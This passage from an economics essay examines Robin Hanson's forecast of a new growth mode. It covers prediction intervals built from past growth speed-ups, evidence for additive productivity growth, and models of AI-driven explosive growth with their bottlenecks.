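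Kremer's point about Belgium answers part of this, because his model concerns the pool of technology that connected countries share and doesn't predict which of them will lead. Christiano adds that a model covering 12,000 years can treat the gap between Britain and China as noise. If China had industrialised on its own a few centuries later, the curve would look much the same. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but a model that can treat a 500-year delay as noise is little help in predicting whether the next acceleration will come in 2047 or 2200.

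Roodman objects to a different part of Garfinkel's argument. Much of the argument tests whether *B* equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, but any positive *B* leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepts that whether *B* is positive is the more important question. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes 1 but includes values only slightly below Roodman's 0.55. Roodman also thinks the mode view has too little theory behind it. He knows of no simple set of equations in which the state of the economy produces occasional jumps, and a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of industry already existed in the Stone Age.

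He concedes, however, that his own tests suggest growth accelerated in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past. Garfinkel's doubts don't amount to support for Hanson's modes. He thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth within each earlier era was irregular, with only a rough ceiling on its speed. If so, the farming era had no constant 900-year doubling time from which to calculate a speed-up factor.

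In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The record before 1500 is indeed ambiguous. After 1500, the long climb towards industry fits accelerating growth, but the sudden nineteenth-century surge and the steady growth of recent decades do not. The dispute most clearly weakens confidence in forecasts of a particular date or speed. Garfinkel still thinks that two past jumps would put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though the exact figure depends on prior assumptions.

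## How sensitive the forecast is to a handful of transitions

Even if Hanson is right that growth jumped from one steady rate to another, his forecast depends on how well a few past jumps predict the next one. Only two of them, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, lie within human economic history. Hanson gets a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode that gave way to hunting.

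The three speed-ups look very similar in his CES fit. He measures each one in doublings, so 7 doublings means a factor of 2^7, or 128, and his three values are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2. Since industry doubles every 6.3 years, these values imply that the next doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is only the spread of three results, not a margin of error. If speed-ups are independent draws from one distribution, a fourth has an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three.

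### A margin of error for the next doubling time

Hanson doesn't publish a margin of error. The calculation that follows is new, not his, and uses only his rounded values. It treats the speed-ups, in doublings, as draws from a normal distribution whose average and spread are unknown. A 95% prediction interval is the range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

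Here *n* is the number of past values and *s* is their standard deviation. The multiplier *t* is larger for small samples because they give a less reliable estimate of the true spread. It is close to 2 for a large sample, 3.18 for four values and 4.30 for three.

The three CES values have a mean of 7.47 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The interval is 7.47 ± 4.30 × 0.38 × 1.155, or 5.6 to 9.3 doublings, which means a speed-up factor between 48 and 650. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time between 3.5 days and 7 weeks.

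The sum of four exponentials has speed-ups of 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 doublings. Their mean is 5.28 and their standard deviation is 2.88, so the interval runs from −5.0 to 15.5 doublings. With a starting doubling time of 15 years, the interval for the next doubling time is about 3 hours to nearly 500 years.

Both formulas fit the same 54 data points about equally well. The CES values give a 95% chance that the economy will double in less than a month in the next growth mode. The values from the sum give a 27% chance of this, and a 23% chance that growth in the next mode will stay below 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Most of the apparent precision in Hanson's forecast therefore comes from the choice of formula.

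Even these intervals depend on too many assumptions. Three or four values are too few to check whether speed-ups follow a normal distribution, or whether that distribution stays the same over millions of years. The calculation also treats the fitted doubling times as exact, although the one for foraging is based on guesses about prehistoric population. Neighbouring speed-ups aren't independent either, because both are calculated from the doubling time of the mode between them. If the farming economy doubled every 1,200 years instead of every 909, the speed-up into farming was smaller than Hanson estimates and the speed-up out of it was larger.

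Both of Hanson's fits can only produce speed-ups. When two exponential curves cross, the faster one takes the lead, so a lasting slowdown could never appear in the list of past transitions. The upper limit of nearly 500 years, which would mean growth 32 times slower than today's, comes from the normal distribution, and the growth formula can't generate it. The sample therefore gives no evidence about whether the next lasting change will be a speed-up, and the intervals apply only if another faster mode arrives.

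### Which past changes count

The CES interval is much wider without the brain mode. Only the two human transitions remain, with values of 7.9 and 7.2, and the multiplier *t* for two values is 12.7. The next doubling time could then be anything from an hour and a half to seven years. Although the two values are close, two similar values are much weaker evidence of a regularity than three.

The forecast depends much less on how one measures the brain mode than on whether one includes it. Measuring it by growth in animal mass alone, without growth in relative brain size, would raise the first speed-up from 7.3 to 8.3 doublings and widen the interval only moderately, to between 1.5 days and 10 weeks.

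The case for including the growth of brains is weak, since whales have the largest brains today but no economy. Including it narrows the interval, but a similar number from an unrelated process would do so just as well. In his 2004 essay, Hanson also counts the speed-up from the expansion of the universe to the growth of brains. Adding that value, 8.2 doublings, would narrow the interval to between 3.4 days and five and a half weeks, though it is hard to see how the expansion of the universe is relevant to future economic growth.

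The number of human modes is also a choice. In Hanson's March 2000 draft, the CES fit had two hunting modes instead of one. With the brain mode added in front, the speed-ups are 4.6, 3.4, 7.2 and 7.2 doublings, and the interval runs from 11 hours to 14 years. The three values in the May version therefore agreed closely only after Hanson replaced the prehistoric data with two other uncertain estimates.

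In the sum of exponentials, the doubtful episode is the mode that doubles every 58 years, which Hanson considers a patch for a slow transition. Removing it without refitting the other terms leaves speed-ups of 7.2, 8.1 and 5.8 doublings. The forecast is then for faster growth, with a narrower interval, but that interval is still far wider than the one from the CES fit.

| Past speed-ups used | Values in doublings | Middle estimate of the next doubling time | 95% prediction interval | Chance of doubling faster than monthly |
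|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES fit | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 13 days | 3.5 days to 7 weeks | 95% |
| CES fit without brains | 7.9, 7.2 | 12 days | 1.4 hours to 7 years | 86% |
| CES fit with older prehistoric data | 4.6, 3.4, 7.2, 7.2 | 7 weeks | 11 hours to 14 years | 39% |
| Sum of four exponentials | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 4.6 months | 3 hours to nearly 500 years | 27% |
| Sum without the 58-year mode | 7.2, 8.1, 5.8 | 6 weeks | 20 hours to 6 years | 38% |

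The middle estimates of the doubling time range from 12 days to under five months, all of which imply far faster growth than today's. If another jump is coming and it will resemble the earlier ones, a very fast economy is a fair central guess under every choice in the table. The claim that the economy would double in weeks depends much more on those choices.

A forecaster in the farming era would have faced the same uncertainty. From the two earlier speed-ups of 7.3 and 7.9 doublings, the method predicts that the growth mode after farming would have a doubling time between two and a half weeks and 455 years. That interval contains industry's doubling time, whether 6.3 or 15 years, but it is too wide to have been useful for planning.

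Forecasts that use the whole curve instead of a few transitions also depend on the choice of data. Roodman fits a hyperbolic model to output since 10,000 BC and gets a median date of 2047 for infinite output. When he starts from a million years ago, the date becomes 2041 with one figure per decade after 1950, and 2060 with one per year. When he stops the data in 2000, his series gives 2031 and De Long's gives 2022.

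### Growth since 2000

Hanson's data end in 2000, so his curves can be tested against growth since then. In the CES fit, the transition to industry is still under way and growth should still be rising. With the rounded parameters of the May version, the fit gives a continuous growth rate of 5.0% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2025, and world product grows 3.8-fold over those 25 years.

Actual growth has been slower than the CES curve. In Roodman's series, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a continuous rate of 3.6% a year, while the curve averages 5.2% over those years and gives a 2.7-fold increase. World Bank data show even slower growth. According to a discussion below the Effective Altruism Forum post *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, the latest full doubling in those data runs from 1997 to 2021, a continuous rate of 2.9% a year. The two series probably differ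 partly because they weight countries differently.

Hanson fitted his curve to De Long's preferred figures, which include an adjustment for new kinds of goods, so neither series is quite the right comparison. The adjustment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth between 1950 and 2000. If it added as much after 2000, the 3.6% would become 4.3%, which is still well below 5.2%.

The shortfall doesn't refute the CES fit. World product in 2019 was about 26% below the curve before any adjustment, and the curve misses growth in some earlier periods by nearly as much. Hanson could reasonably call 20 or 25 years a fluctuation. But the direction of the error counts against the curve, which implies that growth should be speeding up, while official figures for 2025 and 2026 put it at 2.5% to 3.5%.

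The sum of exponentials does better on the same test, implying growth of 4.5% a year since 2000, close to the adjusted 4.3%. It also did better when Hanson tested both formulas on the twentieth century. So the formula that gives a precise forecast did worse on both tests than the one that hardly constrains the next doubling time.

Using measured growth also makes the CES interval much wider. If industry's doubling time is about 23 years, as the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026 implies, and the other modes stay the same, the speed-up from farming to industry falls from 7.2 doublings to 5.3. The forecast for the next doubling time then ranges from 16 hours to 22 years, with a middle estimate of ten and a half weeks, and the chance of doubling faster than once a month falls from 95% to 25%.

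### Whether growth within a mode is exponential

All these calculations assume that a mode has a constant doubling time. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, challenge this assumption for modern productivity. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the US Federal Reserve, not the growth theorist Charles Jones.) They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, which economists often use as a measure of technology. In standard theory, it grows by a constant percentage each year, but they find that it grows by a constant amount.

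If US productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same yearly gain was about 1.25%, and after 60 years it was about 1%. On this view the slowdown in productivity growth needs no special explanation, because economists should never have expected the percentage to stay constant.

Jones and colleagues tested the idea on US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the Second World War. At each date they forecast productivity ten years ahead with an exponential model and an additive one, then shifted weight towards whichever had predicted better. They began with 90% of the weight on the exponential model. Forecast accuracy didn't clearly favour either model until the late 1960s, partly because early growth was too slow for an exponential curve to differ much from a straight line, and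 partly because the yearly gain in productivity jumped in the 1930s. From about 1980 nearly all the weight was on the additive model. The additive model's average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

The result holds in most of the 23 countries they examined, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. Productivity in Taiwan, a famous case of miracle growth, rose almost in a straight line. China was ambiguous, because its productivity stagnated until about 1980 and then rose quickly. They argue that a straight line is a useful approximation and that the data are inconsistent with strong exponential curvature, but say they couldn't rule out a milder curve.

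World product depends on population and capital as well as productivity. Even when productivity rises in a straight line, accumulating capital makes output per hour curve upwards. World product could therefore grow almost exponentially for decades. But if the additive model is right, industry's doubling time need not stay constant in the long run. US productivity took about 40 years to double after 1947 and would take another 80 to double again. Hanson's speed-up from farming to industry would then depend on which decades of the industrial era he used to measure it.

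The additive view has its own list of transitions. Philippon's earlier working paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), traces productivity in the leading economy by joining British figures before 1930 to American ones after it. He finds no growth before 1650, then three periods of linear growth, each steeper than the last. Before 1890 he has to infer productivity from income per person, which he admits takes "heroic assumptions". The table sets productivity at 100 in 1930, and the percentages follow from his yearly gains.

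| Period | Yearly gain in productivity | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Growth jumps at each break and then fades. A forecast based on these breaks is very different from Hanson's. The yearly gain in productivity became 4.4 times as large in 1830 and 9.1 times as large in 1930. Another jump in that range would raise productivity growth from 0.9% to between 4% and 8% a year before it faded again. In Philippon's framework, output per person grows about one and a half times as fast as productivity, so it would grow by 6% to 12% a year, well below the threshold for explosive growth. Without a new break, the growth rate would approach zero, although living standards would keep rising.

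This forecast also depends on very few transitions. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the evidence for the twentieth century compelling but calls Philippon's model incomplete. Philippon suggests that breaks arrive at random, with a chance of 0.5% to 1% each year, but he doesn't explain their size. Growth has sped up so much over the long run that the breaks must have become larger and closer together. The criticism is right about the long run, and the finding that growth is additive is most useful for the decades between breaks. That finding gives good reason to doubt that industry has a fixed doubling time, but we can't use it to predict when the next break will come.

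### What weight remains

In the December 2000 abstract, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster mode. That wording fits the evidence better than the precise doubling times in the body of the May version. In the May version, Hanson also points out that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic as his does now. This is a good reply to someone who rejects the forecast because it sounds strange, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely.

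Karnofsky's argument assumes less than Hanson's. He thinks world growth could speed up dramatically this century, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he considers how his case would change if history were a series of modes instead of one long acceleration. He concludes that either reading makes another speed-up plausible, though modes would weaken the case somewhat. He sees no strong reason why modes should follow any particular pattern, and calls Hanson's extrapolation "merely a best guess" at what to expect if they do. He mainly wants to rebut the idea that growth has always been constant and that forecasts of faster growth therefore need extraordinary evidence. Past jumps are enough to rebut it, even if nobody can estimate the size of the next one.

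Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reaches a similar position, which he calls the ignorance story, without choosing between the two readings. On this view, growth has increased greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another increase. In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending this pattern naively would take growth to 30% within a few decades. Davidson trusts neither that extrapolation by itself nor a simple continuation of recent growth.

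If we know nothing about what causes transitions, however, the probability of another one depends on how we measure time. As a rough illustration, if transitions arrive at random at a constant average rate per year, two in two million years gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 for the next century. But the same two transitions happened within about 27 doublings of world product, and the next century would contain four or five more doublings at today's growth rates. If the rate is constant per doubling instead, the chance is more than one in four. Counting in doublings seems more sensible if transitions depend on the size of the economy, as Hanson supposes, but that is already a theory about their cause.

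Roodman's hyperbolic model gives such extreme outcomes that the expected value of future output is infinite. He also argues that someone who mostly believes in stagnation but gives the model even a little credence must therefore have an infinite average forecast. A small chance of extreme growth can also dominate a finite average. If output has a 99% chance of growing 3% a year for 50 years and a 1% chance of growing a million-fold, the average is about a 10,000-fold increase, while the most likely outcome is a 4.4-fold increase.

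The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason to study unlikely scenarios with large consequences. But the average barely depends on the likely outcome, and it would be nearly ten times smaller if the 1% were 0.1%, so it can't help anyone decide how much credence to give the explosive model.

### The case for steady growth

The evidence for steady growth is more recent and much better measured. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Roodman says the natural forecast from present trends is for world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Poorer countries that now grow quickly should slow as they catch up with the leaders, as Japan did.

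World growth may have peaked already. A comment quoted in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses De Long's figures to put growth in 1955 at a little under 6% a year, almost twice today's rate, although the economy has doubled about four times since then. According to the comment, four doublings always brought faster growth in earlier history. The peak covers only the five years from 1950 and comes from the series adjusted for new goods, so it is less dramatic than it looks. But the slowdown since then is real, and neither a hyperbolic curve nor Hanson's CES fit predicts it.

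Economists who forecast the rest of the century also expect steady growth. In a survey that Davidson discusses, their average estimate for growth in world product per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought growth was at least 90% likely to average below 5%. He warns against treating this as decisive. The economists saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, weren't asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

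Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a single modern transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event, its size is weak evidence about what comes next. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because the prediction extends models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the present world rate, and doubling every two weeks is about 70 times faster still.

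Steady growth is therefore the better forecast for the next decade or two. Over a century the choice is less clear, and Davidson gives the longer record more weight as the horizon lengthens. Roodman also points out that economists lack a simple explanation for steady growth, which weakens the case for forecasting it. Standard models produce constant growth only because their designers assume that some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. Without knowing what has kept growth steady, economists cannot say with much confidence what would end it.

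## What could make an economy double in weeks

Hanson's extrapolation gives a speed for the next growth mode but no cause. Economists who model growth start from a cause, usually machines that can do people's work, and calculate how fast the economy would then grow. Most of their models give a doubling time of two or three years. That is about ten times as fast as growth today but far slower than the weeks Hanson forecasts, so these models don't independently support his extrapolation.

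### Why Hanson looks to labour

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that no improvement in a single industry could start a new growth mode. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small share of a rich economy. Radical nanotechnology, in his view, would only make manufacturing capital very cheap, and manufacturing accounts for less than 10% of US output. If a tenth of output became free and its workers and machines moved elsewhere, the result would be a one-time rise in total output of about 11%.

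Labour makes up a much larger share of the economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and Hanson thinks much of the rest pays for past labour. He therefore expects the next jump to come from something that replaces human workers or greatly improves them.

Hanson's candidate is whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record the place and type of every part of every neuron. They would combine the scan with models of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the emulation would respond to any input as the original brain would. Hanson guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

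Machines have taken over human tasks for centuries without causing such a jump in growth. Hanson says this is because they have mostly raised the value of the tasks left to people, as mass-produced cars raised the wages of car designers. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so a small fall in their price could make them cheaper than people for a huge number of jobs at once.

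He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents and schools raise human ones, which he thinks could easily double or quadruple growth rates. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of workers would then fall just as quickly. A faster-growing economy would also put more resources into computers, making them improve even faster.

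Hanson quantifies only the effect of making workers faster. Doubling or quadrupling the growth rate would cut his 15-year doubling time to seven and a half years or just under four. For cheaper computing, one can use the estimate in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) that computing power doubles roughly every two years. An economy that grew as fast as its computing power would double about as often. For it to double every month, the extra investment in computers would have to speed up growth another 24-fold, and the 2008 article doesn't estimate that effect.

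The 1998 article also sets a demanding condition for a technology to cause very fast growth. Competitors race to start promising projects early, which uses up any unusually high return. A technology therefore raises growth only if it improves the worst project that investors still think worth funding, and to do that it has to make almost every kind of capital more productive. Free electricity generation would fail, Hanson argues, because most of the price that consumers pay is for delivery. A substitute for labour comes closest to meeting the condition, since nearly every project needs workers.

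Hanson later added machine workers to a standard growth model. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI summarise the 2001 version in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. In the model, machines at first do only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, and later do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before machines spread, and afterwards by some 40% a year, which is about the rate at which computing improves. Output then doubles every 2.1 years. The doubling time in this causal model is 50 to 80 times as long as the one to two weeks that Hanson gets from his CES fit.

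### Growth when capital can replace labour

A simple production function shows why replacing labour matters so much:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7.

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is the number of workers. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%. Doubling it again raises output by another 23% but costs twice as much, so investment in machines can't sustain growth by itself.

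If AI systems can do everything workers do, investors can build workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, however large the economy is, and each round of investment pays for a larger one. Growth can then continue without better technology, at a rate that depends on how much people invest and how much output each dollar of investment yields.

Technology adds to this because any number of factories can use the same idea. Erdil and Besiroglu use a US estimate that implies doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%. Doubling the machines, the AI workers and the research effort would then multiply output by 2.5. Because each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, the growth rate itself rises. In their model, growth accelerates even if doubling the physical inputs alone less than doubles output, as long as it raises output by at least 60% (an exponent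 on those inputs above 0.68).

Davidson argues that AI able to do research would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke, and he expects the earlier acceleration in growth to resume by default. He finds it "plausible but far from certain" that growth could pass 30% a year before 2100, though he doesn't derive a particular growth rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu do derive a threshold, from a version of the model in which technology never improves. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that can do one person's work is below

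*s*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *s* is the share of output that people invest. They estimate the cost from the price of computing hardware in 2023 and a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. That gives $15,000 per worker, so investing 20% of output is enough, which is normal for Western countries. But if the brain performs ten times as many calculations, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten, although cheaper hardware makes the condition easier to meet over time.

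The newest of these models, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), divides research into sectors that raise one another's productivity. Better software helps chip designers, for example, and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. If the two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth accelerates without limit. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research lead to infinite growth within six years.

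| Model | Result | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | 40% a year | 2.1 years |
| Davidson, 2021 | Possibly more than 30% a year | Possibly less than 2.6 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, with AI workers at $15,000 | About 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Infinite within six years | Shrinks towards zero |
| Hanson's extrapolation from the CES fit | – | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

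Growth of 30% a year would transform the world, but the economy would then double every 2.6 years, 31 times slower than doubling every month. Only the 2026 model reaches doubling times of weeks. Its curve runs to infinity, so it only passes through that speed and doesn't support a steady growth mode there.

### What a doubling in weeks would require

For output to double in weeks, either the number of machines must double in weeks or each machine must rapidly become more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) treats the full automation of production as the point at which machines can replicate themselves. How fast the economy can grow then depends largely on how long a set of factories takes to build a copy of itself.

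In a 1998 article, Hanson estimates that in 1995 the world's capital, in which he includes people's skills, could have grown by about 10% a year if all of it had been used to make more capital. About a third was used that way, so growth was 3.4%. To double every month, an economy must grow at a continuous rate of 832% a year. Even if nobody consumed anything, capital would have to reproduce its own value in about six weeks, compared with ten years in 1995.

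Very cheap AI workers could in principle close the gap. Rearranging the threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu derived gives

growth rate = 30% × *s* × ($150,000 / cost of an AI worker)^0.7.

| Share of output invested | Cost of an AI worker | Continuous growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $15,000 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 100% | $15,000 | 150% | 5.5 months |
| 20% | $1,500 | 150% | 5.5 months |
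| 20% | $130 | 830% | 1 month |
| 20% | $43 | 1,800% | 2 weeks |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite hardware prices halving about every two and a half years. At that pace, the cost would fall from $15,000 to $130 in about 17 years, so a monthly doubling looks surprisingly close.

However, the formula produces this result by allowing workers to replace machines almost without limit. The fastest growth comes from spending 70% of investment on AI workers and 30% on other capital. If each AI worker costs $130, each has $56 worth of buildings, tools and vehicles, which is too little for even brilliant engineers to build much. A US worker has about $424,000 worth, by the figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

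The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how easily labour can replace capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the production function above. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of free workers would raise output per dollar of other capital at most 3.3-fold. The United States produces roughly $27 trillion a year with capital worth $70 trillion, so at that ceiling, with all output reinvested and no better technology, the economy would double about every six months. At 0.87, the ceiling is about a thousand times higher and hardly matters. Without better technology, whether the economy could double in weeks therefore depends on where in the published range the elasticity falls.

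Construction also takes time, and delays matter far more at these speeds. Suppose a new factory opens six months after investors pay for it. If the economy doubles every month, it was 1/64 as large when they paid, so each dollar has to buy 64 times as much productive capacity as it would without the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years slow growth only a little in their model, but they consider growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, the economy was only an eighth smaller six months earlier.

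The fastest expansion of machine labour so far is in AI chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. That is very fast for a physical industry, but still seven times slower than doubling every month. It also overstates how fast AI hardware could reproduce itself, because the rest of the economy supplies the money, power stations and factories while the chip industry is small.

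### Objections and replies

Many of the objections concern tasks or materials that limit the rest of the economy. In his 1998 article, Hanson argues that if one input always improves more slowly than the rest, it eventually limits the whole process. His example is computer hardware, which became cheap while training experts who understood both computers and their uses stayed slow and expensive. AI that could replace those experts would remove this bottleneck, but not others he lists, such as raw materials, waste disposal and regulatory approval.

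Automating only part of the economy could be enough for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens if people must still do 10% of tasks, tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and AI makes everything else practically unlimited. All existing workers and equipment can then move to the remaining 10%, and output rises 100-fold. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 58% a year.

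But the increase happens only once. A hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings, so output could double monthly only if nearly all of the automation happened within seven months. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that "practically unlimited" is a strong assumption. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Computing capacity has grown enormously since, but more chips don't remove the need for everything else. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent infinite growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

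People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer human service. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay by a US think tank, points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour plus tips. Rich people spend more on human service as other things become cheap, and such services make up a growing share of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who make such arguments rarely say how much growth would still be possible. That objection is fair, and the hundredfold example suggests that a great deal of growth could be possible.

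The essay also covers the question of who would buy all the output. People have only 24 hours a day in which to consume, however rich they become, and if owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a weak objection to a few years of 30% growth, since most of the world is still poor. It is stronger against a growth mode in which output doubles monthly. Output would then rise about 4,000-fold in a year, and almost all of it would have to be invested in machines whose main purpose was to make more machines.

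The Foundation for American Innovation mainly objects that the models are too sensitive to their assumptions. If doubling all inputs slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates towards infinity. Research has also become harder, with the productivity of US researchers halving every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu account for this with an estimate that twice the research yields 25% more technology, which means that doubling technology takes almost nine times the effort. The foundation expects even this return to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough.

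Models of steady growth share this sensitivity. Davidson found that they nearly always need some number to take exactly the right value. The doubt about future returns to research is harder to answer. It grows the further we extrapolate, and within a year or so an economy that doubled monthly would get through as much research as several centuries would produce at the present pace.

More researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates the range of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing. A billion copies of a mediocre researcher would do more work without widening the range of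 tasks they could do.

Regulation could also slow growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to withhold training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that allowed AI while others restricted it would gain so much. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, and to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out both from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s.

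These examples show that rules seldom stop a valuable technology for good, but they can delay it for a long time. The English bans lasted for decades, and even a year is a long delay in an economy that is supposed to double 12 times in that year. Such delays are already common. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

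Growth might also slow before any of this becomes relevant. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady rise in incomes, because it allowed the number of researchers to keep growing. If machines don't take over research before population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and so will incomes. He considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason. The same slowdown would also delay the invention of those machines.

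### Looking for the new sector

If the next mode already exists as a small sector growing at its own fast rate, as Hanson's account implies, AI development is an obvious candidate. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though some companies, such as Anthropic, have differed greatly from that trend.

The table shows how long this growth would have to last for the sector's revenue to equal world product, if world product otherwise grew 3% a year.

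| Sector's present share of world product | Years until it equals the rest of the trend |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 4.3 |

The starting share makes little difference, because if a sector triples every year, starting ten times smaller delays it by only about two years. Its effect on world growth would also show early. When the sector is 0.1% of world product, tripling adds 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth, which is easy to overlook, but a year and a half later it would add a full point.

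But Hanson himself warns that fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down. If the continuous growth rate halved every year after the first tripling, revenue would level off at nine times its present value, and a sector that makes up 0.1% of the economy would never reach 1%. Revenue may also overstate a sector's size, because it includes money that companies pass on to suppliers and some of it replaces spending on other products. But it may understate the value of AI chatbots to their users. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that people would demand far more than the companies' revenue to give them up.

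Even if AI becomes the next growth mode, its present growth doesn't suggest that the economy would double in weeks. The AI sector is tripling every year, which means it doubles every 7.6 months. That is within the five to ten months that results from starting with official growth figures and assuming another speed-up as large as the one from farming to industry. The match may be a coincidence, since young industries grow at all sorts of rates, but on Hanson's theory the sector's growth rate is the best available clue to the speed of the next mode.

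The rest of the economy shows little effect so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, nine in ten said that AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is less than half a percent a year. These answers give no sign that a change of mode has begun. However, executives may misjudge a new technology, and even if Hanson's theory is right, a sector as small as AI wouldn't yet show in the totals for the whole economy.

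### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The models with the fastest growth depend on AI that improves itself. AI systems already help to build their successors, but this alone doesn't make progress accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that engineers have long designed better computer chips with tools that run on earlier ones. For progress to accelerate, each improvement must make the next one easier by more than the growing difficulty of research makes it harder.

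Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI progress would have to speed up research to sustain itself. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency (getting the same capabilities from less computing). Both efficiency and research resources have roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15% more research effort eventually yields 15% more efficiency. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to bring about the next one without more people or chips.

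They compare this threshold with recent experience at Anthropic, whose models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Early 2025 studies had found no clear benefit from AI, but in 2026 the company's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

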